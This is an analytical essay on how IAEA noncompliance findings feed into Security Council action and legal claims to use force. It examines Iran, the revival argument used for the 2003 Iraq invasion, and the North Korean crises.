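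Referral to the Security Council adds little by itself. The September 2026 resolution on Iran, as Al-Monitor quotes it, asks the Director General to report it "and the previously adopted resolutions" to the Security Council, the General Assembly and the IAEA's members. China, Russia and Iran argued before the vote that the Agency had no legal basis for the referral, according to LB.ua's *США провели через МАГАТЕ резолюцію щодо ядерної програми Ірану* (2026). Their objection is hard to reconcile with the Board's duty to report noncompliance, unless they mean the finding was wrong. Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China can veto sanctions.

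The Council can act without a referral and need not act on one, but it can make the Board's requests legally binding. After the Board first referred Iran in 2006, the Council adopted resolution 1696. According to the Iranian-American advocacy group NIAC, the resolution demanded that Iran suspend enrichment, which the Board had requested as a voluntary step to build confidence. Once the Council made suspension mandatory, Iran could break international law even by running declared centrifuges under inspectors' watch.

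### From sanctions to authorised force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other. The Charter allows two exceptions, for self-defence and for military action that the Security Council authorises. Once the Council determines under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, it may impose sanctions or authorise force, but the determination alone does neither.

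Sanctions under Article 41, such as trade embargoes and asset freezes, bind every UN member, but the Council depends on governments to enforce them against their own citizens and companies. White (2004) notes in *The Will and Authority of the Security Council after Iraq* that some states, especially in Africa, stopped observing the sanctions on Libya. The Council never acquired the standing forces that the Charter envisaged for military action under Article 42, so in practice it authorises willing states to use force and leaves the others free to stay out.

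The Council usually gives this permission in a set form of words. According to White, UN practice is to treat a resolution as authorising force when it combines the verb "authorise" with "necessary measures" or, as in the 1990 resolution on Kuwait, "all necessary means". Other words would do if the members agreed that they meant the same thing. Resolution 1441 of November 2002 declared Iraq in "material breach" and warned of "serious consequences", but White concludes that it did not authorise force, because a resolution means what the Council as a whole understood by it, whatever its sponsors say afterwards. The United States and Britain had removed an explicit authorisation from their draft and assured the other members that the text contained no hidden trigger for the use of force.

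Some governments have taken a looser view. According to White, they claimed over Kosovo in 1999 and again over Iraq in 2003 that once the Council has identified a threat to the peace, states may enforce its demands without its express permission. If that were the law, a referral followed by a stern resolution would come close to a licence for force. White replies that the claim comes from the few states that wanted to use force, and that most others have rejected it. He also warns against treating silence as consent, since weaker states may fear the consequences of protesting. His position seems stronger, because the ban on force is among the most basic rules of international law and a handful of states cannot change it by violating it. The ban also covers threats, so a government that cites a finding while threatening to bomb needs a legal basis for the threat too.

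### Can a finding support a claim of self-defence?

Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Neither breaking a safeguards agreement nor owning a nuclear weapon is an armed attack. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and hardly anyone argues that their neighbours may attack them for that alone. A government that relies on a finding must therefore argue that the breach is evidence of a future attack, and lawyers have long disagreed about how early a state may act against one.

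On the strictest reading, the attack must already have begun. Many lawyers also accept defence against an attack that is about to happen, and take their test from the *Caroline* affair of 1837, in which British forces destroyed an American steamer supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, later insisted that Britain show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Xu (2025), in *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain*, accepts force before an attack only if the attack is truly imminent. She argues that hostile speeches and weapons a state might build in future are not enough, and that the state using force bears the burden of justifying it.

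Lawyers who favour a looser reading reply that Webster's test suits an army massing at a border, but that a nuclear attack might come with no visible preparation and leave its victim unable to respond. They would ask whether a state has its last effective chance to stop an attack that its enemy intends. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, formerly the British Foreign Office's chief legal adviser, proposed that states weigh how probable an attack is, how much damage it would do and whether they are likely to have another chance to prevent it, although he was writing about armed groups. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 went further, claiming a right to act even when the time and place of an attack were uncertain. Some lawyers who accept anticipatory self-defence reject that claim. White cites one of them, Christopher Greenwood, as conceding that the Security Council may act against a threat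 that is not imminent but that states may not do so on their own.

Suppose inspectors report that a country cannot account for enough highly enriched uranium to make a bomb, and the Board finds it in noncompliance. On Xu's reading, the finding does not entitle anyone to attack, because missing uranium is not an attack and does not show that one is about to start. On the last-chance reading, it could matter a good deal, because the material might never be found again once it is hidden. But the finding would only help show what the country could do, and a government would still need evidence that the country meant to build a weapon and use it. Many findings show less than this, because they concern old experiments or sites that inspectors could not visit. A problem with the last-chance reading is that the less inspectors know, the easier it becomes to claim that the last chance is about to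 pass.

Self-defence must also be necessary, meaning that nothing short of force would have worked. A finding can help either side of this argument. A government may point to years of ignored demands as proof that it tried everything else. But a recent finding can still lead to referral, sanctions and more inspections, and a state that attacks before anyone has tried these will struggle to show that force was a last resort. Xu argues that this is part of why the June 2025 strikes on Iran were not lawful self-defence.

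A veto does not give states a general right to take over the Security Council's work. White points out that governments adopted the Charter knowing that the Council might fail to act, and preserved the right of self-defence for that reason. A veto may show that diplomacy has failed, but it does not turn a distant danger into an imminent attack.

The last requirement, proportionality, limits a defender to the force it needs to end or prevent the attack. Someone who accepts the last-chance reading might justify destroying an enrichment plant as proportionate. On a strict reading, there is no attack to measure the response against. On either reading, a finding about undeclared material at one site is poor support for a campaign against a country's government or its whole armed forces.

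Xu also describes a theory, based on the work of the Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein, that would make imminence irrelevant. It holds that two states already at war may keep fighting until one has destroyed the other's capacity to fight, without justifying each operation separately. If that is correct, an attacker in such a war does not legally need a safeguards finding. Xu rejects the theory. She quotes Michael Schmitt, an American specialist in the law of war, who accepts that self-defence continues while hostilities are "relatively uninterrupted" but thinks states should reassess its basis when the conflict changes significantly after a lull, for instance when one side starts bombing nuclear sites.

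### How drafters try to prevent a resolution's later use

Governments that vote for sanctions often worry that someone will later cite the resolution as permission for war. They can reduce that risk by naming the article they are acting under. Chapter VII contains the power to authorise force as well as the power to impose sanctions, so a resolution that says only "acting under Chapter VII" leaves room for argument. The wording "acting under Article 41" makes that argument much harder to make. Drafters used it in the resolutions that imposed sanctions on Iran, and again in Resolution 2231 of 2015. In the text reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, that resolution invokes Article 41 for the clause that ended the earlier measures once the IAEA had verified Iran's nuclear steps.

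As a second safeguard, resolution 1718 on North Korea and resolution 1737 on Iran both state that "further decisions will be required" if more measures prove necessary. This counters any claim that continued defiance triggers the next penalty automatically. States that want more measures must return to the Council, where a veto can stop them. Resolution 1929 of 2010, also on Iran, states that nothing in it "compels" states to use or threaten force. This is weaker than it sounds, because the worry is that the Council might seem to permit force, and hardly anyone fears that it will require force.

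Drafters can also set an end date or name a body that can end the permission. White notes that when the Council endorsed the US-led force in Iraq in 2004, it promised to end the mandate if the Iraqi government asked. The 1990 authorisation to expel Iraq from Kuwait had no end date, which helped the United States and Britain to claim in 2003 that Iraq's later breaches had revived it. White thinks the Council had already withdrawn the permission in 1991, when it reserved to itself "such further steps as may be required" to carry out the ceasefire resolution.

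Expiry dates can also hasten coercion. Resolution 2231 included a snapback procedure that could restore suspended UN sanctions on Iran without a new vote subject to veto. Both the resolution and the procedure were due to lapse in October 2025. Britain, France and Germany started the procedure on 28 August, about seven weeks before it expired.

Sponsors can also word a resolution to keep the option of force open. White believes that the United States and Britain put "material breach", "serious consequences" and a reference to the 1990 authorisation into resolution 1441 so that they could rely on them in later arguments. Limiting clauses are a good defence against the claim that the Council authorised a war, but they do much less to stop a government from citing the resolution as evidence of defiance when it claims self-defence or tries to win over foreign opinion.

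### What the IAEA says about attacks on nuclear facilities

The IAEA's own members have repeatedly condemned attacks on nuclear facilities. In September 1985, after Israel had bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor and Iraq had bombed Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr, the General Conference adopted resolution 444, *Protection of Nuclear Installations Devoted to Peaceful Purposes Against Armed Attacks*. It declares that any armed attack on a peaceful nuclear facility, or threat of one, violates the principles of the UN Charter, international law and the IAEA Statute. It also urges states to adopt binding rules against such attacks, which implies that no specific ban yet existed. Under the Statute, the General Conference can only make recommendations on such matters, so the resolution does not bind governments, but it is evidence of what they thought the law was.

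In 1990 Iran proposed a further resolution, numbered 533. According to the IAEA record of the debate, India wanted to protect every "peaceful" installation, whereas Iran's text covered "safeguarded" ones. The Conference rejected India's change by 55 votes to 10 and passed the resolution by 46 votes to 7, with 28 abstentions. Argentina and Brazil, which had nuclear plants outside safeguards, voted against it. So did France and the United States, which said the matter belonged elsewhere. The American delegate also opposed letting the Agency judge in advance what would violate the Charter or international law.

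Iran, Germany, Egypt and five other states proposed a draft for the UN General Assembly's *General and Complete Disarmament* (1990), which stated that an attack on a safeguarded facility would require the Security Council to act at once, including under Chapter VII. The attacker, not the state under inspection, would then face the threat of sanctions.

No general treaty banning such attacks followed. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions gives nuclear power stations special protection in wartime but does not extend it to enrichment plants. The General Conference discussed the subject again in 2009 and noted the earlier resolutions in *Prohibition of armed attack or threat of attack against nuclear installations* (2009), but it added no new prohibition.

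Iran tried again in September 2025 with a draft that condemned the attacks on its sites. It withdrew the text after the United States warned it might cut its funding for the Agency, as TRT World's *Iran retracts its UN resolution over nuclear site attacks* reports. Iran's ambassador said he was deferring action until the next year's conference, according to Naharnet's *Iran withdraws resolution banning attacks on nuclear sites following US pressure*. In September 2026 Iran called for a "zero-tolerance policy" on such attacks (Press TV's *Iran calls for ‘zero-tolerance’ policy on attacks against nuclear facilities at IAEA*, 2026).

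The choice between "peaceful" and "safeguarded" affects how an attacker can use a noncompliance finding. Under the 1985 wording, an attacker can argue that a facility was not "devoted to peaceful purposes", and a finding that the IAEA cannot rule out diversion makes that easier to argue. The 1990 wording depends on whether the facility is under safeguards, which outsiders can check. A noncompliance finding does not end a safeguards agreement, and the Board normally responds to one by demanding more inspection. A declared plant therefore keeps its protection under the 1990 resolution even when its owner has broken the rules elsewhere. An undeclared plant has a much weaker claim to protection.

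## How were findings on Iraq used to justify force between 1991 and 2003?

The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1993 and 1998 and invaded it in 2003. Each time they cited Security Council findings that Iraq had broken the terms on which the 1991 Gulf War ended. Their lawyers argued that a breach revived the Council's 1990 permission to use force, not that a breach alone permitted an attack. Over the twelve years, the findings grew older and less closely connected to the use of force. By March 2003, inspectors in Iraq could find no sign of the nuclear programme that had led to the first finding.

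### The ceasefire terms and the strikes of 1993

The Council set the terms of the ceasefire in resolution 687 of April 1991. *Authority of the President Under Domestic and International Law*, a US Justice Department opinion, quotes the central demand that Iraq "unconditionally accept the destruction, removal, or rendering harmless, under international supervision" of its chemical and biological weapons and of its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The Council made similar demands about nuclear weapons. It put the IAEA in charge of those and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with the rest.

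Inspectors soon discovered that Iraq had been enriching uranium in secret. On 18 July 1991 the Board found Iraq in noncompliance, its first such finding against any state. Within a month the Council took up the finding in resolution 707, which it adopted unanimously. The Council condemned Iraq for violating both the ceasefire and its safeguards agreement, and demanded complete disclosure and unrestricted access. It also told Iraq to stop all nuclear activity except for agricultural, industrial and medical uses, a stricter limit than the NPT sets.

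The Board's finding mattered less once the Council had imposed its own disarmament terms, because the Council could then declare new breaches without waiting for a Board vote. Most of the later breaches concerned obstruction, such as interference with inspectors' flights. The American and British legal case for force relied on the Council's words.

Findings on Iraq were first tested as a justification for force on 13 January 1993, when American, British and French aircraft attacked the country. Britain's Attorney-General (2003), Lord Goldsmith, later traced the legal basis for the strikes to two statements by the Council's president, on 8 and 11 January, which condemned particular Iraqi failures to observe the ceasefire. The UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, said that the raid had a mandate from the Council, and the UN's top lawyer had accepted in an opinion of August 1992 that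 a serious breach could revive the permission to use force. But the coalition split after an American missile raid near Baghdad a few days later, when France complained that Washington had gone beyond the resolutions.

These strikes are the best precedent for the use of findings as a licence. The Council had spoken within the previous week, and UN officials agreed that the permission was still available. Later attacks had less support. *Storms, Foxes, and Nebulous Legal Arguments* (2005), an article on the legal justifications for force against Iraq, points out that American lawyers who defended the 2003 war mentioned the strikes of 1993 and 1998 but did not discuss those of 1996 and 2001. This omission makes the practice look more settled, because it leaves out strikes that other states rejected. The United States found little support at the UN for its 1996 strikes, and critics of the 2001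 strikes included Russia, China, France, Turkey and the Arab League.

### From resolution 1154 to Operation Desert Fox

Iraq kept restricting inspectors, and in early 1998 American officials threatened a large bombing campaign unless it gave the inspectors unconditional access. They said existing resolutions authorized it. *By passing the Security Council* (Lobel and Ratner, 1999) reports that other permanent members replied that no resolution allowed an attack without the Council's approval, and that most of the Council opposed military action. Secretary-General Kofi Annan flew to Baghdad and secured an agreement on access, which the Council endorsed in resolution 1154 on 2 March. The Council warned Iraq that a violation would have the "severest consequences" but did not say who would impose them.

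The United States and other governments read this wording differently as soon as the Council adopted it. Thomas Pickering, a senior State Department official, said the next day that a material breach would lift the ban on force that had come with the ceasefire. Another American spokesman called the resolution's final wording less relevant than the private discussions around it. Many of the other governments had voted for the wording because it did not authorise force.

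Lobel and Ratner thought this kind of ambiguity dangerous because it lets the states that do the fighting also decide what the war is for. They argued that the Council must state clearly what it authorises force for, and that lawyers should read vague permissions narrowly. Malaysia had raised a similar worry in January 1991, when it said that the coalition was drawing a "blank cheque" on a resolution Malaysia had supported. Lobel and Ratner also compared the Council with the US Congress, which lost much of its control over war after presidents began to treat budget laws as permission to fight.

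Iraq suspended cooperation with the inspectors in August 1998. The Council condemned this in resolution 1194 and stopped its regular reviews of the sanctions. On 31 October Iraq ended all cooperation with UNSCOM, and five days later the Council condemned the decision in resolution 1205 as a "flagrant violation" of the ceasefire terms. Both resolutions passed unanimously, but neither authorised force. Iraq backed down in mid-November and the inspectors resumed work, but a month later UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was still not cooperating fully. He withdrew his staff at American urging and without consulting the Council. On 16 December the United States and Britain began Operation Desert Fox, four days of air strikes.

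Britain relied chiefly on resolution 1205. This was a much weaker licence for force than the statements of 1993, because the Council had adopted it six weeks earlier to condemn a decision that Iraq had since reversed, and had not used the term "material breach". The IAEA's position further weakened the case on nuclear weapons. Its *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) stated that as of December 1998 "there were no unresolved disarmament issues in the nuclear area", although the Agency still had questions about the past programme. Lobel and Ratner were finishing their article when the bombing began, and added a note saying that both sides had repeated the arguments of February unchanged.

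### How UNSCOM became a source of intelligence

In early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to spy on Iraq for its own purposes. The commission had needed outside intelligence from the start, because Iraq hid equipment and documents and moved them ahead of inspections, and UNSCOM had no agents or satellites. It relied on governments to lend it specialists, and in the mid-1990s it began to intercept the radio traffic of Iraqi units it suspected of moving the hidden material.

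The Iraqi security services whose communications were intercepted for UNSCOM also guarded Saddam Hussein. A recording that might help an inspector find missile parts could therefore also help an air force find the president's bodyguards. In 1998 American intelligence took over much of the listening. Scott Ritter, an American inspector who had helped to set up the operation, resigned that August and later said that Washington had taken control of it and kept much of the intelligence collected. Newspapers also reported that American technicians had hidden listening devices in UNSCOM's remote monitoring equipment without telling the commission. US officials replied that they had been helping UNSCOM overcome Iraqi concealment. Many of the buildings hit in Desert Fox belonged to the security services covered by the intercepts, which made it easy to believe that inspections had supplied the target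 list.

The spying affair helped to end UNSCOM. Iraq had long called the commission's inspectors spies, and after 1999 other governments could no longer dismiss the charge. UNSCOM never returned to Iraq. In December 1999 the Council replaced it with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which employed its inspectors directly instead of borrowing them from governments. Its head, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, was willing to accept intelligence from governments but insisted that UNMOVIC give them none in return. Iraq still kept UNMOVIC out for almost three years. It had other motives, including anger at the sanctions, so it's hard to say how much of the delay the spying caused.

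The gap in inspections also hurt the IAEA, which the newspapers had not accused. For four years it could study Iraq only through satellite images and other outside information, which it later said were no substitute for inspections on the ground. The last full account of Iraq's weapons therefore dated from 1998, and no one could update it before governments began to cite it in the argument for war.

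### The revival argument, step by step

On 8 November 2002 the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1441. It declared that Iraq "has been and remains in material breach" of the ceasefire terms, gave it a "final opportunity" to comply under tougher inspections, and recalled earlier warnings of "serious consequences". The United States and Britain later rested their legal case for the invasion on this resolution. The most careful statement of that case is the secret advice that the Attorney-General sent to Prime Minister Tony Blair on 7 March 2003. Goldsmith first dismissed the alternatives. He saw no imminent attack that would justify self-defence and no humanitarian emergency, and he did not think that international law recognised the broader American doctrine of pre-emption. That left the revival argument, which has eight steps:

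1. In resolution 678 of November 1990, the Council authorised states to use "all necessary means" to drive Iraq from Kuwait and to restore peace and security in the area.
2. The ceasefire resolution of 1991 suspended this permission without ending it, and no later resolution ended it.
3. If Iraq violates the ceasefire terms so seriously that it destroys the basis of the ceasefire, the permission revives.
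4. In paragraph 1 of resolution 1441, the Council found that Iraq had committed a violation of this kind.
5. In paragraph 2 it gave Iraq a final opportunity, which put the consequences of that finding on hold.
6. In paragraph 4 it decided in advance that false statements in Iraq's weapons declaration, and any failure to cooperate fully, would be a further material breach.
7. Paragraph 12 says that if inspectors report such a failure, the Council must meet to "consider" the situation. It does not say that the Council must decide anything.
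8. Iraq did not take the final opportunity.

If every step of the argument holds, the invasion had the Council's permission, and Goldsmith remarked that it would then take place under UN authority, not in defiance of the UN. He also noted that the argument allowed force only if it served Iraq's disarmament and was proportionate to that aim. Changing the government could not be the objective, although it might be lawful if disarmament required it.

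He accepted the first three steps, though he conceded that few academic lawyers did. He thought a "reasonable case" could be made for steps four to seven, but he would not promise that a court would agree, and thought one "might well" require another Council decision. The last step was a question of fact. He wrote that it needed "hard evidence of non-compliance and non-cooperation" and that the views of UNMOVIC and the IAEA would be "highly significant".

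The American argument was simpler because it hardly relied on resolution 1441. The US Justice Department held that existing resolutions gave "continuing authority" for force, partly because resolution 678 had also authorised states to uphold "all subsequent relevant resolutions". The department counted the ceasefire resolution among these. Critics answer that the phrase covers only the resolutions passed between August and November 1990, before resolution 678 itself. The United States also treated whether Iraq was in breach as an objective fact that any member state could establish for itself. Goldsmith knew of no other government that held this view.

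### Who could decide that Iraq had failed?

The British government itself had always maintained that, since the Council had set the ceasefire terms, only the Council could decide whether Iraq had broken them badly enough to justify force. This is the strongest point against step seven. If the Council only had to discuss the breach, not judge it, the invasion could go ahead even if an overwhelming majority of members spoke against it, as Attorney General Goldsmith told Blair.

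The Iraq Inquiry's *Advice on the Legal Basis for Military Action*, part of Sir John Chilcot's official British investigation, records that this had troubled Goldsmith from the beginning. Four days after the Council adopted resolution 1441, Foreign Secretary Jack Straw told him that it plainly meant "Comply or else". Goldsmith answered that the question was who would decide the "or else". Straw replied that the Council could have explicitly reserved the decision to itself and had chosen not to.

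Straw's argument had some support, because France and Russia had proposed wording that required a further decision and had not obtained it. American officials took this as proof that everyone understood what had been agreed. Goldsmith found them sincere when he visited Washington in February, but he noticed how much he was relying on their word. Apart from their word, he had "a couple of telegrams" in which French negotiators admitted knowing that the United States would never accept a text requiring a second decision. The French might equally have accepted the compromise because it let them argue later that a second decision was necessary.

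Members' explanations of their votes support the critics, though not conclusively. Mexico and Ireland said that force would need another decision. Syria said that the resolution should not be interpreted as authorising any state to use force, and the joint statement of France, Russia and China seemed to imply the same. Many delegations welcomed the text's lack of "automaticity", which the United States and Britain took to mean only that the Council would hold a discussion first. The two governments had assured doubtful members that the resolution contained no automatic trigger, which weakened their argument in March that it had contained one from the start.

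Desert Fox probably made other Council members more careful in drafting the next finding. Goldsmith told the Iraq Inquiry that, after resolution 1205, members understood that the United States and Britain would treat any new finding of breach as permission to attack at once. They therefore wanted a "firebreak" between the finding and the use of force, which the final opportunity and the promise of another meeting in resolution 1441 were supposed to provide.

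Michael Byers, an international lawyer, regards the adoption of an intentionally ambiguous resolution as a pragmatic recognition of the law's limits, combined with a wish to keep the rules intact for better times. The ambiguity also secured a unanimous vote, since a text that settled the question of force either way would have lost support, and the resolution brought inspectors back into Iraq after four years. I still think Lobel and Ratner's older concern carries more weight, because governments can postpone a disagreement about force only until one of them wants to use it.

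### What the inspectors reported in early 2003

IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002 and worked until 17 March 2003. The IAEA's final report lists 237 inspections, nearly all unannounced, at 148 places. Iraq let the inspectors into every site they asked to see, including presidential compounds and private homes, "without conditions or delay". The uranium the Agency had sealed years before was still there. Fewer than a third of the staff who had worked on enrichment centrifuges before 1991 remained in the company that succeeded their group.

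Director General ElBaradei told the Council three times that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. On 27 January, he said that with Iraqi cooperation they could give "credible assurance" within a few months that it had not done so (UN News, *IAEA chief*, 2003). On 14 February, he added that intrusive inspections could assess whether a weapons programme existed even without a state's full cooperation (UN News, *IAEA chief sees no proof of illegal nuclear activity*, 2003). On 7 March, he reported "no evidence or plausible indications" of a revival (PBS, 2003).

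He also rejected the two best-known pieces of evidence for a revived programme. Iraq had tried to buy strong aluminium tubes, which some governments believed it wanted for centrifuges. The IAEA investigated at length and found nothing to suggest a use other than rockets. The documents describing a sale of uranium from Niger were forgeries. The Agency did not treat the forgery as proof that Iraq had never looked for uranium elsewhere, and it said it had run out of time to complete its overall review.

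The findings on chemical and biological weapons and missiles were less clear. According to the United Nations (2003) record of the 7 March meeting, Blix's inspectors had found some empty chemical munitions and a missile that exceeded the permitted range, and Iraq had begun to destroy the missiles under supervision. They had found no evidence of the mobile biological laboratories or underground factories that intelligence agencies had described. Iraq's declaration of 7 December had provided no new documentary evidence. Blix thought that Iraqi cooperation had improved since the end of January, but he could not call it the "immediate" cooperation that resolution 1441 demanded. He said that verifying disarmament would take months rather than weeks or years.

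A government could therefore say truthfully that Iraq had not done everything the resolution required. Step six of the revival argument required only a failure to cooperate fully, and a state can fail to cooperate without having banned weapons. But ministers usually spoke about the weapons, and the inspectors' reports contained very little to support what they said.

### How the findings outlasted the facts

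The Iraqi nuclear programme that the Board and the Council condemned in 1991 was real. By October 1997, the IAEA had found no indication that Iraq could still produce weapon-usable nuclear material in any quantity of practical significance. Yet in 2002 the Council declared that Iraq "has been and remains" in material breach. It could legally do so because the breach covered all of Iraq's obligations together, but the phrase did not distinguish the nuclear issues, which had been nearly settled, from the chemical and biological ones, which had not.

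The finding had no expiry date, and only the Council could withdraw it, even if the IAEA reported that it had no unresolved disarmament issues. Sanctions would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had met the ceasefire terms, so the United States or Britain could keep them in place with a veto. Although the finding had needed wide agreement to make, one permanent member's objection was enough to preserve it.

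Iraq made things worse by secretly destroying many of its chemical and biological weapons in 1991, although the ceasefire required it to do so under international supervision. Without supervision, it lost the best means of proving that the weapons were gone. In March 2003 Blix was still trying to work out how much anthrax Iraq had made and how much it had poured away. He treated the missing quantities as uncertainties, but politicians often presented them as stockpiles.

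His list of unresolved issues also shows the effect of the inspectors' absence. He told the Council that the list contained much information about the position at the end of 1998 but much less about the years since, because little was available. Governments were suspicious about those years, which was reasonable given Iraq's record, but relying on that record alone became unreasonable once inspectors had returned and were reporting what they saw.

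### The search for a second resolution

Goldsmith had advised that the safest legal course was to obtain another resolution. On 7 March, Britain, the United States and Spain circulated a revised draft, which the Iraq Inquiry reproduces. It did not authorise force. The sponsors were in effect asking for one more finding. The Council would decide that Iraq had failed to take its final opportunity unless, by 17 March, the Council concluded that Iraq was cooperating fully. Goldsmith thought this would be enough, because the Council's 1990 permission would provide the authority to use force.

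The draft also reversed the effect of the veto. Iraq would have been judged to have failed unless the Council voted that it had complied, and any permanent member could have blocked that vote. The snapback procedure for Iran used a similar device twelve years later. But to get the draft adopted, the sponsors needed nine votes and no veto, and they could not be sure of either. France said on 7 March that it would not let through a resolution that authorised the automatic use of force, while Russia and China saw no need for a new resolution. Blair had suggested in public that Britain might disregard an unreasonable veto. Goldsmith told him that there was no such exception in law, and that a French veto would be hard to call unreasonable if most of the world opposed the war too.

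As the chance of winning a Security Council vote faded, the legal advice became firmer. Admiral Sir Michael Boyce, the head of the armed forces, wanted a plain answer on whether the war would be lawful, and the government's senior solicitor wanted one for civil servants. On 13 March 2003 Lord Goldsmith, the attorney general, concluded that the "better view" was that war would be lawful without another resolution. This still left the question of whether Iraq had failed to comply. His office wrote to Downing Street on 14 March to ask Blair to confirm that it had, and the next day Blair's private secretary replied that this was the prime minister's "unequivocal view".

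On 6 March 2003, Blair told his Cabinet that it was for the Security Council to determine whether Iraq was cooperating fully. Nine days later, the revival argument, which had begun with a finding by the Council's fifteen member governments, relied on a finding by Blair himself. The Iraq Inquiry found that senior ministers should have considered the question on the basis of formal advice, and that the Cabinet never received the written advice of 7 March, which set out arguments on both sides. The inquiry did not rule on whether the war was legal, but Chilcot said in 2016 that the circumstances in which the government decided it had a legal basis were "far from satisfactory".

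The sponsors announced on 17 March that they would not put the draft to a vote. MEED's *Prominent UK lawyers dispute legality of war on Iraq* (2003) reproduced the opinion of the barristers Rabinder Singh and Charlotte Kilroy that an attack without a new resolution would break international law. Bindman's *Tony Blair and the Iraq war* recounts that Elizabeth Wilmshurst, deputy legal adviser at the Foreign Office, resigned over the decision to go to war. On 19 March Blix was still presenting the Council with a programme for future inspections, in a statement collected in the Acronym Institute's *A Peaceful Path to Disarmament* (2003). The invasion began within hours. An addendum to Kirgis's *Armed Force in Iraq* (2003) describes letters sent to the Council the next day, in which Britain claimed a right to enforce the disarmament resolutions and the United States claimed that the 1990 authorisation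 had revived.

The American and British effort to get a second resolution is evidence that both governments valued political licence. Washington believed it already had the legal authority it needed, yet it joined weeks of lobbying, both to help Britain and for its own benefit. The lack of a second resolution contributed to opposition to the war. In the House of Commons, 139 MPs from Blair's own party supported an amendment saying that the case for war was not yet established. Turkey's parliament had refused on 1 March to let American troops invade from its territory, after the country's president had argued for waiting on the UN. It is unclear how many of these legislators a second resolution would have won over, since many opposed the war on other grounds.

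The limits are just as plain, because the invasion went ahead. Blair still won his vote in the Commons, although Goldsmith had told Straw in November that a parliamentary resolution would have no bearing on the position in international law. Domestic consent partly replaced the international approval that Britain had failed to get. The war's supporters could also point doubters to resolution 1441 and twelve years of Iraqi defiance. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Illegal, Yes; Lawless, Not So Fast* (2003) describes the American position as a claim to be "almost legal", and says US officials evidently saw a moral and political difference between that and simple lawlessness. It also reports that traditional allies and much of the rest of the world declared themselves "thoroughly unpersuaded".

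All fifteen Council members had agreed in November 2002 that Iraq was in material breach, but four months later the sponsors could not count on nine votes to declare that Iraq's final chance was over. A finding of breach did not lead most governments to accept a war, even when they had voted for the finding. The finding seems to have mattered more to governments that were already inclined to fight and needed something to show their officers, lawyers and legislators.

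The invading states still sought the Council's approval after the invasion. White calls this approval the "golden fleece" that powerful states seek, and cites the great diplomatic effort put into resolutions in 2003 and 2004 on the occupation of Iraq, a multinational force and the new interim government. Blix judged in February 2004 that these states had damaged the Council's authority and their own credibility by acting impatiently and without its support.

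## Why did findings on North Korea and Iran lead to sanctions and not to war before 2025?

The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in 1993 and 2003 and Iran in 2006, but before 2025 no government went to war with either country over its nuclear programme, probably mainly because both could do great damage in return. Sanctions also gave alarmed governments something to try first, and the Council worded its resolutions so that nobody could plausibly claim they authorised force. The two findings on North Korea did not lead directly to UN sanctions, which the Council imposed only after the country had tested a bomb.

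### North Korea's two findings

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors check its declarations until 1992. It told them that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. The IAEA's samples suggested that it had done so several times, and American satellite photographs showed two sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that looked like hidden waste stores. In February 1993 Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, asked for a special inspection of both sites. North Korea said they were military and refused. In March it announced that it would leave the NPT, which requires three months' notice. On 1 April the IAEA's Board found North Korea in noncompliance and reported it to the Security Council, by 28 votes to 2 with 4 abstentions. China was one of the two that voted against.

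The Board could not establish whether any plutonium was missing, or how much, but North Korea had clearly kept the inspectors out. In May the Council adopted resolution 825, which China let pass by abstaining. The Council asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and honour its safeguards agreement, but did not invoke Chapter VII or threaten any penalty. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect.

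A more serious crisis came a year later, in May 1994, when North Korea began unloading the fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon and refused to let inspectors set aside the rods that could have shown how much plutonium it had made earlier. On 10 June the IAEA Board cut off most technical assistance to North Korea, which left the agency three days later. The United States began seeking support in the Security Council for sanctions, which North Korea said it would treat as an act of war.

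William Perry, the US Secretary of Defense, had a plan drawn up to bomb the reactor. He later wrote that the strike would have succeeded but would probably have started a general war. According to the journalist Don Oberdorfer, American commanders expected 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in the first 90 days of such a war. Perry did not recommend the strike. He and his colleagues preferred sanctions, but they thought even sanctions might start a war, so they wanted to send reinforcements first. They were discussing the reinforcements with President Clinton on 16 June when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang to say that Kim Il Sung had agreed to a freeze.

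Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea shut down its reactor and reprocessing plant under IAEA monitoring. In return, the United States promised fuel oil and two power reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material. North Korea did not have to satisfy the inspectors about its past nuclear work until much of the first new reactor had been built. Construction never got that far, so the special inspection that North Korea had refused, which led to the noncompliance finding, never took place.

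The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors and in January 2003 again announced its withdrawal from the NPT. On 12 February the Board reported it to the Council a second time, by 31 votes to none, with China in favour and Russia and Cuba abstaining. The Council discussed the matter in April but adopted nothing, largely because China wanted to handle it through talks.

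In early 2003 the United States was preparing to invade Iraq, where inspectors had free access and could find no nuclear programme. North Korea had expelled IAEA inspectors and had enough plutonium in its spent fuel for several bombs. If findings and evidence had decided which country was attacked, the United States would have been preparing to attack North Korea instead.

### What the sanctions on North Korea allow

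North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006, and five days later the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1718. The Council did not need the IAEA's Board of Governors to interpret a nuclear explosion. It declared a clear threat to international peace, acted under Article 41, and banned trade with North Korea in heavy weapons, luxury goods and anything useful for nuclear weapons or missiles. It also froze the assets of those involved in the weapons programmes.

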